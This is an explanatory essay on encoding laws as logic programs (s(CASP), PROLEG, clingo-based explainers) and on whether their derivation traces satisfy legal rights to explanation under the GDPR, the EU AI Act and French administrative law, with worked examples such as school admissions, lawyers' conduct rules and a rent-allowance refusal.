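Madrid's schools may also award a few points for circumstances they choose themselves. Under s(LAW), a pupil who would otherwise be refused a place can obtain one through such a criterion if the criterion serves the purpose of the procedure and is not unlawful. Even then, s(LAW) creates one model in which the school applies the criterion and another in which it does not.

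Student 5 meets none of the ordinary requirements but is a foreign pupil, and the school has a criterion for foreign pupils. The explanation gives the criterion's purpose, which is to promote diversity, and ends with the words "it is assumed that the criterion foreign_student is met". s(LAW) used the same wording for the force majeure, although no fact about student 5 is in doubt. The open question is whether the school will use its discretion. The family can't settle that with a document, but they could ask the school what it has decided.

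Student 6 belongs to an ethnic group that the school wants to favour. The explanation confirms this and that the criterion promotes diversity, but it also shows that the criterion is illegal because it discriminates by race. The family can therefore see why more proof of ethnicity would not help. The program did not derive the illegality from discrimination law; it relies on a manually entered fact that this criterion discriminates by race. It contains no such fact about the criterion for foreign pupils, so negation as failure treats that criterion as lawful. The tree contains no analysis of whether that criterion discriminates by nationality.

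s(LAW) leaves the matter open at roughly the point where judicial review stops in Spain. Arias and colleagues explain that a judge can check whether the right body made the decision, followed the procedure, served the rule's purpose, respected general principles of law and got the facts right, but can't ask why the body preferred one lawful option to another. Most Spanish legal scholars also reject fully automated decisions where an official has discretion. Arias and colleagues therefore propose that the software check the fixed requirements, set out the lawful options and leave the choice to the competent body. The derivation can justify each option, but if the official owes the family a reason for choosing one, the official will have to write it.

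The British program dealt with discretion more simply. Section 3(4) of the 1981 Act allowed the Secretary of State to extend a period of twelve months to six years if he thought fit in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the standard period and another for the longer one, which also required the Secretary of State to have decided to allow it. A derivation that used the second rule would stop at that decision. Section 44(2) as enacted did not require the Secretary of State to give any reason for a discretionary decision on an application, so the programmers might have had nothing more to enter.

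Limits on discretion are easy to encode backwards. Section 40(5) forbade the Secretary of State to deprive people of citizenship under that section "unless" satisfied that it was not conducive to the public good for them to remain citizens. Kowalski considers encoding this as a rule that the Secretary of State is satisfied if he has deprived someone of citizenship. The program would then infer the required state of mind from the decision itself, and the limit would have no effect. Kowalski instead makes the Secretary of State's satisfaction an extra condition of the power to deprive, so the program has to establish it before concluding that he may act.

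### Rules that override other rules

Rule 34 of Singapore's professional conduct rules for lawyers, which covers executive posts outside a lawyer's own firm, has exceptions at several levels. Paragraph (6) bars lawyers from taking such posts in businesses except as paragraphs (2) to (5) allow. Paragraph (4) permits some of them, but "subject to paragraph (1)", which contains further prohibitions. Paragraph (5) overrides one part of paragraph (1) but is subject to the rest. Jason Morris encoded the rule at Singapore Management University and published an annotated version, with slightly amended legal text, as *Rules as Code Demonstration in SWISH and s(CASP)*.

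Morris explained the method in *Scasp*, a thread on the SWI-Prolog forum. Suppose section 1 of a law provides that birds fly, and section 2 provides that, despite section 1, penguins do not. The usual encoding adds an exception for flightless birds to the rule for section 1, although section 1 itself contains no exception. Morris leaves it out. Each rule records its conclusion as "according to section 1" or "according to section 2", and separate statements record that the two conclusions conflict and that section 2 overrides section 1. A conclusion "legally holds" if a rule reaches it and no other rule defeats it. When the legislature adds an exception, the programmer can add a matching block of code without rewriting the older rules. A trace can also name the rule that prevailed and the one it defeated.

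The notebook's example is Jill, a lawyer who has been offered the job of chief executive of MegaCorp. One of the facts is that the job would interfere with her legal practice. Under the amended paragraph (1), the program derives that she must not accept. When asked whether she may accept, it returns "false" without reasons.

Morris suggests getting the reasons through a dual, by querying the negated statement. The notebook's sample query refers to a rule called "r34", but the encoding only has rules such as "r34_3" and "r34_4". The query would therefore succeed for anybody, including a lawyer who was free to take the job, and its explanation could not show what actually prevents Jill from accepting. It would be better to ask why paragraph (4) does not permit her to accept. Her facts satisfy all of that paragraph's conditions except the requirement to meet the conditions of the Second Schedule,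 and the program has no information about those. Meeting them would overcome paragraph (6), but it wouldn't be enough while the job interfered with her practice, because paragraph (1) overrides paragraph (4).

In another version, the user doesn't know whether the job would interfere. The program returns eight derivations of the prohibition. Four assume that the job would interfere, and four rely on paragraph (6) without any assumption. Since Jill must refuse either way, an interview program doesn't need to ask her about this. For Student 4, by contrast, the outcome depends on the missing documents.

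There are four derivations under paragraph (6) because two terms are each satisfied in two ways. MegaCorp qualifies as a "business entity" both as a corporation and as an "other entity", and selling widgets qualifies as a "business" both as a trade and through a circular definition under which a business includes any business. The four combinations aren't four legal grounds, so a reader who counted the printed justifications would think the case against Jill stronger than it is. A drafter might find the duplication useful, though. Encoding the original rule had already exposed a misuse of the word "business", which led to the amendment. Morris (2021) discusses this use of the technology in *Constraint answer set programming as a tool to improve legislative drafting*.

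Morris told swi that encoding a whole statute with stated priorities makes the program very slow, because it has to find out what every section concludes before it can decide whether one conclusion holds. Readable explanations also need many more sentence templates. Morris did not know whether the method would work for sufficiently complicated rules.

### Who has to prove it?

A court has to decide even when the evidence is insufficient, and the burden of proof determines who loses in that case. According to *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020), part of this burden is producing evidence. The party relying on a rule must produce evidence for its ordinary conditions, and the opponent must produce evidence for its exceptions.

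Japanese judges use a theory of this kind, the theory of presupposed ultimate facts, to decide civil cases on incomplete information. Satoh's *PROLEG* presents a programming language based on it. Lawyers had trouble understanding negation as failure, so in PROLEG they write general rules and exceptions separately, with no "not". This changes only the notation, because software can turn every exception back into a "not" condition. *Beyond Logic Programming for Legal Reasoning* (Nguyen, Toni and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented law that gives friends a right unless they work together. In Prolog, the rule gives friends the right if the program cannot show that they work together.

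Satoh's own example has an exception to an exception. On 1 January 2018 Alice agreed to buy real estate from Bob for $200,000. On 1 March she rescinded the contract on the ground that she was a minor. But Bob had threatened her on 1 February to make her do so, because he wanted to sell to Charlie for more. The question is whether Alice can demand the property. Slightly simplified, the rules are:

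```
Alice can demand the property
    if the contract is valid

the contract is valid
    if Alice and Bob agreed to it
    EXCEPTION: Alice rescinded it as a minor

Alice rescinded it as a minor
    if Alice was a minor
    and she declared the rescission after the agreement

she declared the rescission
    if she told Bob that she was rescinding
    EXCEPTION: Bob had threatened her beforehand
```

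The threat came before the declaration, so the declaration does not count. There is therefore no rescission, so the contract stands and Alice can demand the property.

Removing one fact at a time shows which party has the burden of proving it. Without evidence of the threat, the rescission is effective and Alice loses, so when the trace shows "no evidence that Bob threatened Alice", she needs to find some. Bob needs evidence that Alice was a minor, because his exception fails without it and she wins. The program has failed to find a fact in both cases, and the position of that fact in the rules determines which party should look for evidence.

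The Madrid encoding is harder to read in this way. The regulation requires pupils to prove their level of English, but the program encodes the requirement as an exception, which might suggest that the school has to show that a pupil's English is inadequate. The exception contains a "not" of its own because the proof has to come from the pupil. Student 2 is refused because the certificate is known to be missing. When nobody knows whether a pupil has one, as with student 4, s(LAW) can assume either answer, so the program does not settle who loses for lack of proof. Section 1(2) does settle it for Rose, whose citizenship stands until somebody shows the contrary. s(CASP)'s stock phrase "there is no evidence" leaves out who had to supply the evidence, which a claimant needs to know.

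PROLEG has about 2,500 rules drawn from the civil code and Supreme Court decisions, mainly on contracts. It supports only the last stage of a judgment, after a judge has decided what happened on the evidence and matched those events to the legal terms. The threat would be missing from the facts the program receives if Alice never mentioned it, or if she described it in court and the judge did not believe her. The derivation would be the same in both cases, although in the first her lawyer should have raised the threat, and in the second the lawyer would have to challenge the judge's finding.

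## Why are these traces proposed as explanations, and what does the law require?

Alice's lawyer can use the derivation to decide how to contest the result. Supporters of logic programs want anyone who receives an unfavourable automated decision to be able to do the same.

Rotolo and Sartor (2023) argue in *Argumentation and explanation in the law* that because the state can impose legal decisions by force, the people who make them must give reasons and show why these outweigh the reasons on the other side. A trace sets out such reasons in a form that a person can work through, because it names the rule behind each step and the facts that satisfied it. Student 2's family in Madrid could compare the step about English with the regulation, send in a certificate, or argue that the exception should not cover their child.

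Logic programs also have an advantage over human judges. Legal theorists distinguish how a judge reaches a decision from the justification the judge publishes. In *Dobbs*, the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion in the United States, the majority justified its decision with doctrines about how to read the constitution, but someone looking for causes might point to the judges' politics or religion. As Rotolo and Sartor explain, a rule-based system can justify its result with the same inferences that produced it. For an opaque machine-learning system, somebody has to construct the justification separately, as an imitation of what the system did.

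Rotolo and Sartor don't think a record of how a decision came about is enough. Such a record can include wrong turns that nobody needs to defend. A derivation leaves these out, but if it is only a simple chain from facts to conclusion, it also leaves out the competing rules and why they were overridden. They therefore prefer programs in which rules can conflict and some outrank others, as in Morris's encoding of the rules for Singapore's lawyers.

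They also use three abstract rules to show that one conclusion can have several correct explanations. With invented content, the rules might be:

```
r:  X lives in the street  ⇒  X is a resident
s:  X is a resident        ⇒  X may park there
t:  X drives a lorry       ⇒  X may not park there
s outranks t
```

A lorry driver who lives in the street may park there. One explanation is the chain through r and s. Another is the whole set of rules and facts, including rule t and the reason it does not apply. A third is the fact that the driver lives in the street, because without it rule t would apply and parking would be forbidden. All three are accurate, so a public body that promises to explain its decisions still has to find out which kind the law requires.

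### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated processing of personal data, whether by a neural network or a short logic program. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A benefits office will usually rely on a law instead, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

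Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The duty to provide this information may not apply if an official really decides each case and uses the program only for advice. But an organisation can't avoid the duty just by passing the result to somebody else. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

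For years lawyers disagreed about whether these articles gave anyone a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that they do. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment was made, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted that assessment.

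An Austrian court held that this was not enough, but the city authority that had to enforce the ruling thought the agency had already complied. CK went to court again, and an expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check these, the expert also wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

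The EU judges reasoned that the right to an explanation is meant to let people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons. CK was therefore entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, even if the procedure is complex, and it must let her see which of her data the agency used. The agency also had to explain how it arrived at the unfavourable result, since the score it had given her did not account for the refusal.

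The judges then ruled that an organisation can't comply just by handing over a complex formula or algorithm, or by giving a "detailed description of all the steps", because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

### What the ruling means for a trace

A full trace of a large program is a detailed description of all the steps. A public body therefore can't meet its duty by attaching pages of s(CASP) output to a refusal, even if every line is correct. The judges objected to length and difficulty, though, and Dana's explanation had only four lines. An explanation that short could plausibly meet the duty even though it includes every step of the derivation.

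For longer derivations, somebody has to decide what to cut. The purpose of the right suggests a test: keep whatever the person would need to contest the decision. The short version of Dana's explanation would fail this test because it left out the exception. A trace does well on the requirement to identify the data, because the facts at the ends of its branches are the data that supported the result. Whether it also reports what was "actually applied" depends on how the software produces it, particularly if the software builds the explanation after the decision.

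Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges held that an organisation making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude all such information in advance, as Austria's generally did. A company that encodes a statute for a government might also claim that its program is a trade secret. The statute is public, but the company's interpretation of it is in the code, and a claimant may need to see that interpretation to find an error.

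### Explaining by what would have changed the result

Under the judgment, a court could also find it sufficient, for profiling like CK's, to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the facts would have changed the outcome. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also mentions this option.

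A logic program can produce such statements by changing a fact and running the query again. If a case depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 20 ways to change one of them and 190 ways to change two. Testing all 210 would take just over a minute at 0.34 seconds per query, the time s(CASP) took on the heart-failure program. Dates and amounts have many more possible values, but the rules contain the thresholds that matter. Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, warns that for models that even their developers may not fully understand, counterfactual explanations could be costly to produce and still only approximate.

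The result is exact only if the right facts can vary. For Student 4 in Madrid, "You would have obtained a place if you had received the benefit" is true only if we assume that the English certificate exists. A search can also turn up useless advice, such as to have been born a year earlier, so a programmer has to mark which facts a person could change or dispute.

A counterfactual about somebody's data also takes the rules for granted. The Australian job seekers could have received an accurate one stating that the system would not have cancelled their payments if they had attended their appointments. This would have directed their attention to their own conduct and away from the missing decision by an official. The judgment's suggestion covers only changes in personal data, but Rotolo and Sartor's contrastive explanations can also identify rules whose presence or removal would change the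 result. If the current law had been encoded beside the old rule, such a comparison could have exposed the error.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendments would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. The proposal lists when automated decisions are allowed and specifies that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

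According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), governments resisted parts of the package, and a compromise draft that circulated among them in early 2026 appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks on a final text can start once the European Parliament has a position too, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the institutions adopt that text, the existing Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of the right to an explanation apply.

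### The AI Act's right, and when it begins

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation for people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. They can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that decide on school admissions, eligibility for public benefits and creditworthiness. It also lists safety components of critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them.

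Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. A family could use it against a school whose staff considered the program's answer before refusing a place. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mostly matters for decisions in which a human took part.

Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, although the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from that date to 2 December 2027. The postponement, made in July 2026, covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists no exception to the August 2026 date for it.

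The Article 86 right may have little practical effect before the end of 2027. Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. One could argue that Article 86 does not depend on Article 6, because it refers to the list directly. Even then, under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Organisations using systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, but not until 2 August 2030. Read literally, these provisions would allow a benefits office with an unchanged system to refuse an Article 86 request until then.

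In Bulgaria, a customer sued by a telecoms company over unpaid bills has already tried to rely on Article 86, arguing that the company had to explain its automatic calculation of fees. The Sofia court asked the Court of Justice, among other questions, whether a company must disclose its algorithm and source code (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, counted two references on Article 86 and thought that neither could succeed on that basis yet, partly because of timing. Telecoms billing is also not on the Annex III list, and a program that multiplies minutes by a tariff may not be an AI system.

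### Is a logic program an AI system?

The same doubt affects programs like the one for the British Nationality Act. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as decisions. Recital 12, which explains the definition, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Sadri and her colleagues wrote every rule in their program, so it seems to fall outside the definition. Yet the recital also includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that infer from encoded knowledge, which fairly describes Prolog.

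The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 support treating such programs as AI systems. They include expert systems and deductive engines among the techniques that can make software an AI system, and give the example of early medical programs that drew conclusions from symptoms using rules supplied by doctors. They exclude basic data processing, in which software follows explicit instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. A Prolog engine searches for rules and chains them together, so it is closer to the medical programs. The July 2026 regulation also lists "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" among its types of AI system, but that list specifies which systems an assessment body is qualified to check, so it doesn't settle whether a particular program is an AI system.

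The guidelines are not binding, and their distinction can produce odd results. A programmer could write Dana's rule in Prolog or as an "if" statement in a payroll program. Both versions would give her the same answer for the same reasons, but the Prolog version might count as an AI system and the payroll version as ordinary software. A public body that wanted to avoid the Act's duties would have a reason to prefer the payroll version, although that version wouldn't print a derivation unless somebody added that. The choice would make no difference under the GDPR, which doesn't define AI systems.

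### France requires the operations

France has more specific rules for public bodies, in its code on relations between the public and the administration. Article L. 311-3-1 covers individual decisions based on algorithmic processing, including those in which an official makes the final decision. The decision must include a notice that the administration used an algorithm. People can then request the rules that define the processing and the main features of how it was carried out. Exceptions apply to matters such as national defence and public security.

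Article R. 311-3-1-2 specifies what the administration must provide on request, in intelligible form and without revealing secrets protected by law:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data processed and where they came from
- the parameters and any weights, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations carried out

A derivation meets the last requirement almost directly and contains much of the information needed for the third. It usually doesn't show where the data came from, but programmers could store the source beside each fact and print both.

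In 2018 France's Constitutional Council added a condition for decisions made by algorithm alone. The administration must control the processing well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. The administration therefore can't rely solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without its control and approval. Hand-written rules meet this condition easily, since they change only when someone edits them.

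A public body can satisfy both the French emphasis on detail and the EU judges' demand for concision, though the two seem to conflict. It can send a short explanation with the decision and keep the full derivation for people who request it, although the short explanation is harder to write.

### One refusal, written three ways

Suppose a French town uses a logic program to decide applications for a rent allowance. Applicants must have lived in the town for at least twelve months and have a monthly income of no more than €1,200. Nadia moved there on 1 February 2026 and applied on 1 October. Her income is €1,260. The full trace of her refusal might read:

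```
Nadia does not receive the rent allowance, because
    Nadia has not lived in the town for 12 months, because
        Nadia moved to the town on 1 February 2026, and
        Nadia applied on 1 October 2026, and
        the time between these dates is 8 months, and
        8 is less than 12.
```

This trace covers the operations that French law requires the town to disclose, and the twelve-month parameter. The town would still have to add the source of the date and the program's part in the decision. Because the trace has only two simple conditions, it might also be concise enough for the GDPR. A real scheme with dozens of definitions and exceptions would produce a much longer trace.

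A short statement of reasons could be:

> The town refuses your application for the rent allowance. Article 3 of its rules requires twelve months' residence. According to your lease, you moved here on 1 February 2026, and you applied after eight months. A computer program made this decision and no official reviewed it. You may request details of the program's calculation and ask an official to reconsider.

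This version best fits the GDPR duty because it identifies the data and the principle applied in words that Nadia can use to object. French administrative law separately requires authorities to state the legal and factual grounds in writing when they refuse a benefit to which people who meet the conditions are entitled. The second and third sentences state those grounds, and the fourth contains the notice about the algorithm. If Article 86 applied, the fourth sentence would also describe the system's role.

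The counterfactual is shorter still:

> You would have received the allowance if you had lived in the town since 1 October 2025 and your monthly income had been €1,200 instead of €1,260.

The EU judges suggested this form for credit profiling, and a court might accept it here, but it would not meet the French duties alone because it doesn't cite the rule or set out the operations. Unlike the other two versions, it reveals the income limit. The program stopped at the residence condition and never tested Nadia's income. Asking s(CASP) for every derivation of the refusal would not reveal the limit, because the dual rule for a failed income test first requires the residence test to succeed. The limit appears only when the program searches for changes that would have led to an award and finds that longer residence alone isn't enough.

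## Does the trace report what the program actually did?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports the process that produced the decision. The trace of Nadia's refusal is faithful, even though it leaves her unaware of a second obstacle. It correctly omits her income, which the program never tested. Whether other traces are faithful depends on how the software produces the printed text from the answer.

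### The tree is the proof

A trace's faithfulness is easiest to defend when the system reasons backwards from a query. Such a system can answer only by finding a proof, and it prints the proof it found rather than a plausible explanation constructed afterwards by a second program. Arias and colleagues define s(CASP)'s justification tree as also including the proof that the answer breaks no constraint. The same query on the same rules and facts gives the same tree, so an auditor can repeat a decision years later if the public body has kept all three. The auditor can also check any line of the tree by looking for the rule that connects it to the lines beneath it.

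Some Prolog programs print explanations using commands that programmers put inside the rules. Theseider Dupré's *Explainable Answer Set Programming for Legal Decision Support* (2023) discusses one that decides cases on the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A rule checks its conditions, prints a sentence (for example, that the case is admissible) and reports success. If Prolog later abandons that line of reasoning, it cannot remove the sentence, so the explanation includes a step that did not contribute to the result. Prolog also does not check that each sentence matches the rule around it, so the programmers have to ensure this themselves.

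### What the search tried and dropped

Even when the tree is the proof itself, it doesn't record the whole run. Peter's tree, for example, omits the routes to citizenship that failed for his father, William. This matters little to a claimant, since a failed attempt to show that William became a citizen by adoption has no bearing on whether he became one at commencement. But a programmer may need to see the failures, because if a misspelt name made a rule fail when it should have succeeded, the tree for another, successful route would not show the error.

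The omission matters more when the order of the rules carries part of their meaning. The human-rights program uses Prolog's "cut", a command that stops the engine from trying later rules once one has succeeded. Its rules on admissibility, slightly simplified, run like this:

```
reject the case as inadmissible  if it is not well founded
reject the case as inadmissible  if the applicant suffered
                                 no significant disadvantage
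otherwise accept it as admissible
```

The last rule has no conditions of its own. A tree of the successful proof would show nothing beneath "the case is admissible", because the grounds for admitting the case are the two earlier failures. s(CASP)'s dual rules avoid this problem. Theseider Dupré rewrote the decision on Article 6 itself as an answer set program in which the failure of an earlier group of rules is a condition of the later ones. The printed explanation of a violation then includes the facts that the applicant was the victim and that the case was admissible.

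### One reason out of several

Arias and colleagues use an eye clinic to show how s(CASP) treats a conclusion with more than one ground. The patient is a short-sighted student who likes sports and is afraid of touching their eyes. The program recommends an intraocular lens, which a surgeon implants in the eye. To get there it has to rule out laser surgery, and the relevant rules are roughly these:

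```
the patient should have laser surgery
    if the patient is short-sighted
    and not [the patient is short of money]
    and not [the patient should have a corrective lens]

the patient should have a corrective lens
    if the patient is short-sighted
    and not [the patient should have laser surgery]

the patient is short of money
    if the patient is a student
    and not [the patient has rich parents]
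```

In paraphrase, the part of the tree about surgery is:

```
there is no evidence that the patient should have laser surgery, because
    the patient is short-sighted, justified above, and
    the patient is short of money, because
        the patient is a student, and
        there is no evidence that the patient has rich parents.
```

The corrective lens would also rule out surgery, but the tree does not list it as a reason. Arias and colleagues note that one reason is enough and that s(CASP) generates only one. Asking for further answers would not produce the other, because the version of the dual rule that mentions the lens applies only to patients who are not short of money. Similarly, the program could not reach the limit on Nadia's income until she met the residence condition. To print every derivation, s(CASP) would have to use less efficient dual rules and search for longer. Arias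 and colleagues think this should be an option.

If the student has rich parents, the printed reason no longer holds. The same query still succeeds and s(CASP) still recommends the implanted lens, so the lack of money was not necessary for that answer. But the answer is now weaker, because the lens rules out surgery and the absence of surgery justifies the lens. s(CASP) accepts such a circle, which passes through two negations, only as an assumption. The lack of money had made the lens the only possible recommendation, but the program now has a second stable model in which the student has laser surgery and no lens.

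Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the outcome would have happened but for the event in question. Nadia's short residence fails that test. Her trace gives it as the reason for the refusal, but if she had lived in the town for twelve years, the program would still have refused her because of her income. The "because" in a trace marks a ground that is sufficient for the conclusion under the rules, but the conclusion might still hold without it.

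The number of derivations can also grow exponentially. Cabalar and Muñiz (2023), in *Model Explanation via Support Graphs*, use the example of a prisoner and a row of firing squads on consecutive hills. Each squad has a captain and two riflemen, who both fire on the captain's signal. A shot from either rifleman prompts the next captain to signal, and the last squad aims at the prisoner. The program has a single stable model, but an explanation can cite either rifleman's shot in each squad, so n squads give 2^n explanations of the death, or 1,024 for ten squads. The prisoner would still die if any one rifleman were removed, but would survive without the first captain's signal, which appears in every explanation. In a program without "not" conditions, a fact passes the but-for test exactly when every derivation uses it.

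A benefits scheme can produce the same growth. If an award requires five conditions and the claimant meets each in three ways, there are 3^5 = 243 derivations. Nobody needs to read them all, because a list of the three ways under each condition has only 15 entries and contains the same information. To overturn the award, an official would have to disprove all three grounds for at least one condition. An official who relied on a single trace might disprove all five of its grounds and find that the award still stood.

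Arias and colleagues describe their trees as minimal, meaning each contains only what its own proof needs. All 1,024 explanations of the prisoner's death are minimal in this sense, so minimality isn't enough to choose one. Cabalar and Muñiz let the user ask for one, several or all of the explanations, or state a preference among them.

### Answers that come from a different kind of search

Most answer set solvers build a complete set of conclusions rather than reasoning backwards from a query. Clingo, for example, guesses that some statement is true, works out what follows, and continues until it has a full set or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it records the combination of guesses responsible as a new constraint, backs up and tries again. This conflict-driven search is fast, but it produces a list of true statements with no proof attached. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*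 points out that most explanation methods for these programs therefore have to reconstruct the reasoning once the answer is known.

The survey's own example, after the Grimms' tale of the Bremen town musicians, shows the consequences. A donkey is 25 years old, and any donkey over 10 counts as old. The rules are:

```
a donkey is sold        if it is old and not [it is a musician]
a donkey is a musician  if not [it is sold]
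```

The donkey is sold in one of the two answer sets and is a musician in the other. Three tools explain the sale as follows.

| Tool | Explanation of the sale |
|---|---|
| xclingo | It is a donkey, and it is old because it is 25. |
| xASP2 | The same, plus an assumption that it is not a musician. |
| s(CASP) | The same, plus no evidence that it is a musician, because the program assumes that it is sold. |

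All three explanations are correct, but the donkey's age cannot have made a solver return the sale, because the donkey is just as old in the answer set where it becomes a musician. The solver had to guess, and its first guess depends on its internal settings. The s(CASP) explanation comes closest to showing this, because in its last line the sale depends on assuming the sale.

xclingo's graphs do provide quite strong guarantees. *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) presents the original version, which gets its results from clingo and then constructs the derivation trees. The later version uses the definition in Cabalar and Muñiz, which starts from a finished answer set and assigns a different rule to each true statement. The rule must have that statement as its conclusion, and all its conditions must hold in the set. Arrows run from each rule's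 positive conditions to its conclusion, and the graph is an explanation if they never form a circle. Cabalar and Muñiz prove that every answer set has at least one explanation. For programs in which no rule has an "or" in its conclusion, they also prove the converse, that any set of statements that satisfies all the rules and has such a graph is an answer set.

A reader of one of these graphs can therefore be sure that the rules support every statement in it and that no statement supports itself through its positive conditions. But the definition refers only to the rules and the finished set, so someone who guessed the set or copied it from another solver would get the same graph. The graph contains no information about the order of the search or why the solver arrived at this set.

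xASP2 works from the same kind of input. Alviano, Trieu and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations for Answer Set Programming*, give it a program, one of its answer sets and the statement to explain. It rebuilds the answer set with simple inferences, such as that a statement is false because every rule for it fails, and it assumes as few further statements false as it can. Alviano and colleagues prove that a minimal set of assumptions always exists, but there may be several. *Generating explanations for answer set programming applications* (2021), on the tool's predecessor, contains a program in which one statement gets two different graphs, depending on the assumptions chosen. One graph includes a statement that is missing from the other. Either graph could explain an answer that the solver found in a single search, so neither can count as a record of that search.

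How much this matters depends on the number of answer sets. If a program has only one, every correct solver must return it, and how the solver found it makes no difference to the decision. A reconstructed graph then gives a claimant the rules and facts that support the result, which is probably what the EU judges meant by the principles "actually applied". If there are several, the choice among them was part of the decision, and the graph leaves it out. *XAI-LAW*, whose Italian criminal-law tool uses both xclingo and xASP, suggests that judges could reasonably accept conclusions that hold in every answer set and look more closely at those that hold in only a few. A public body could apply the same rule before it sends a decision.

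Even with a single answer set, a graph can miss the rule that determined the outcome. Suppose we add a constraint that no donkey over 21 may be a musician. The sale is now the only possible outcome, but xclingo's graph for it is the same as before, because constraints have no conclusion and so never appear in these graphs. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* describes a contrastive method that would find the constraint. The user asks why the donkey is sold rather than a musician. The answer gives the rules that lead to the sale, the rule that would have made the donkey a musician, and the constraint that would have to be removed to allow that. The survey names no software that implements this method. This kind of answer would be more useful to a claimant, since people who ask for an explanation usually have another outcome in mind.

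### Steps that the display leaves out

A faithful tree can still become a misleading text if the settings drop the wrong lines. Dana's short explanation lost its exception this way, and constraints are easy to lose too. Arias and colleagues extend their program about Bob, who stays home on Mondays, with a friend who visits on Tuesday with her baby and a constraint that nobody should take the baby to the opera. When asked when Bob goes to the opera, s(CASP) now excludes both Monday and Tuesday. The first part of the tree explains Monday, but the reason for Tuesday is in a separate branch, where s(CASP) checks the constraint. If an author chose to display only the statement about the opera, readers would see that Tuesday is excluded but find no mention of the baby.

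The heart-failure program's English explanation ends with the claim that global constraint number 1 holds. A doctor would have to open the program to find out what that constraint requires. xclingo has a similar weakness, because its explanations omit any statements the author hasn't annotated.

Keeping the complete tree on file protects against this, and s(CASP) can produce a web page where readers expand the branches they want. An automatic test that runs the program on only the facts in the short explanation, and checks whether it reaches the same conclusion, would not detect the exception missing from Dana's explanation. Given only the fact that she works for Acme, the program cannot derive that anyone needs her on site. Negation as failure treats that as false, so the program still concludes that she must work from home, and the explanation passes the test.

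### Grounds that new facts cannot upset

A stricter requirement would catch it. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, in *Stable Normative Explanations* (2022), call an explanation stable if its facts still support the conclusion after somebody adds any further facts that don't contradict those already there. Dana's job at Acme is not a stable explanation of her duty to stay home, because the duty disappears if somebody adds that Acme needs her on site. A stable explanation would have to include an established fact that Acme does not need her there.

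The idea comes from defeasible logic, in which some rules outrank others. Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in a follow-up paper, illustrate it with the law on consumer credit. The law forbids credit business in general, permits it for people with a licence, and bans people who are insolvent, and the ban outranks the licence. A trader has a licence but is also insolvent:

```
licence     ⇒  may do credit business
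insolvent   ⇒  banned
banned      ⇒  may not do credit business
the rule on bans outranks the rule on licences
```

A program given only the licence as a fact would derive that the trader may do business and print a faithful trace of that derivation. The explanation is unstable, because adding the insolvency reverses the result. The insolvency is a stable ground for the opposite conclusion, since nothing else in the example's rules can defeat the ban. Each side in a dispute would like to know which of its grounds are stable, but an ordinary trace does not show this.

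In this logic, a computer can quickly apply the rules to a given set of facts, even for large programs, but checking whether an explanation is stable is much harder. That problem is co-NP-complete, which means that the time needed by every known method can grow exponentially with the number of possible further facts. If 20 more facts might or might not come to light, there are 2^20 combinations, a little over a million. Governatori and colleagues conclude that, without additional shortcuts, it is not generally feasible for a system to question users until it has a set of facts that guarantees the outcome. Showing that an explanation is unstable can be much easier, since one fact that upsets it is enough, and a lawyer who knows the exceptions will often think of one quickly.

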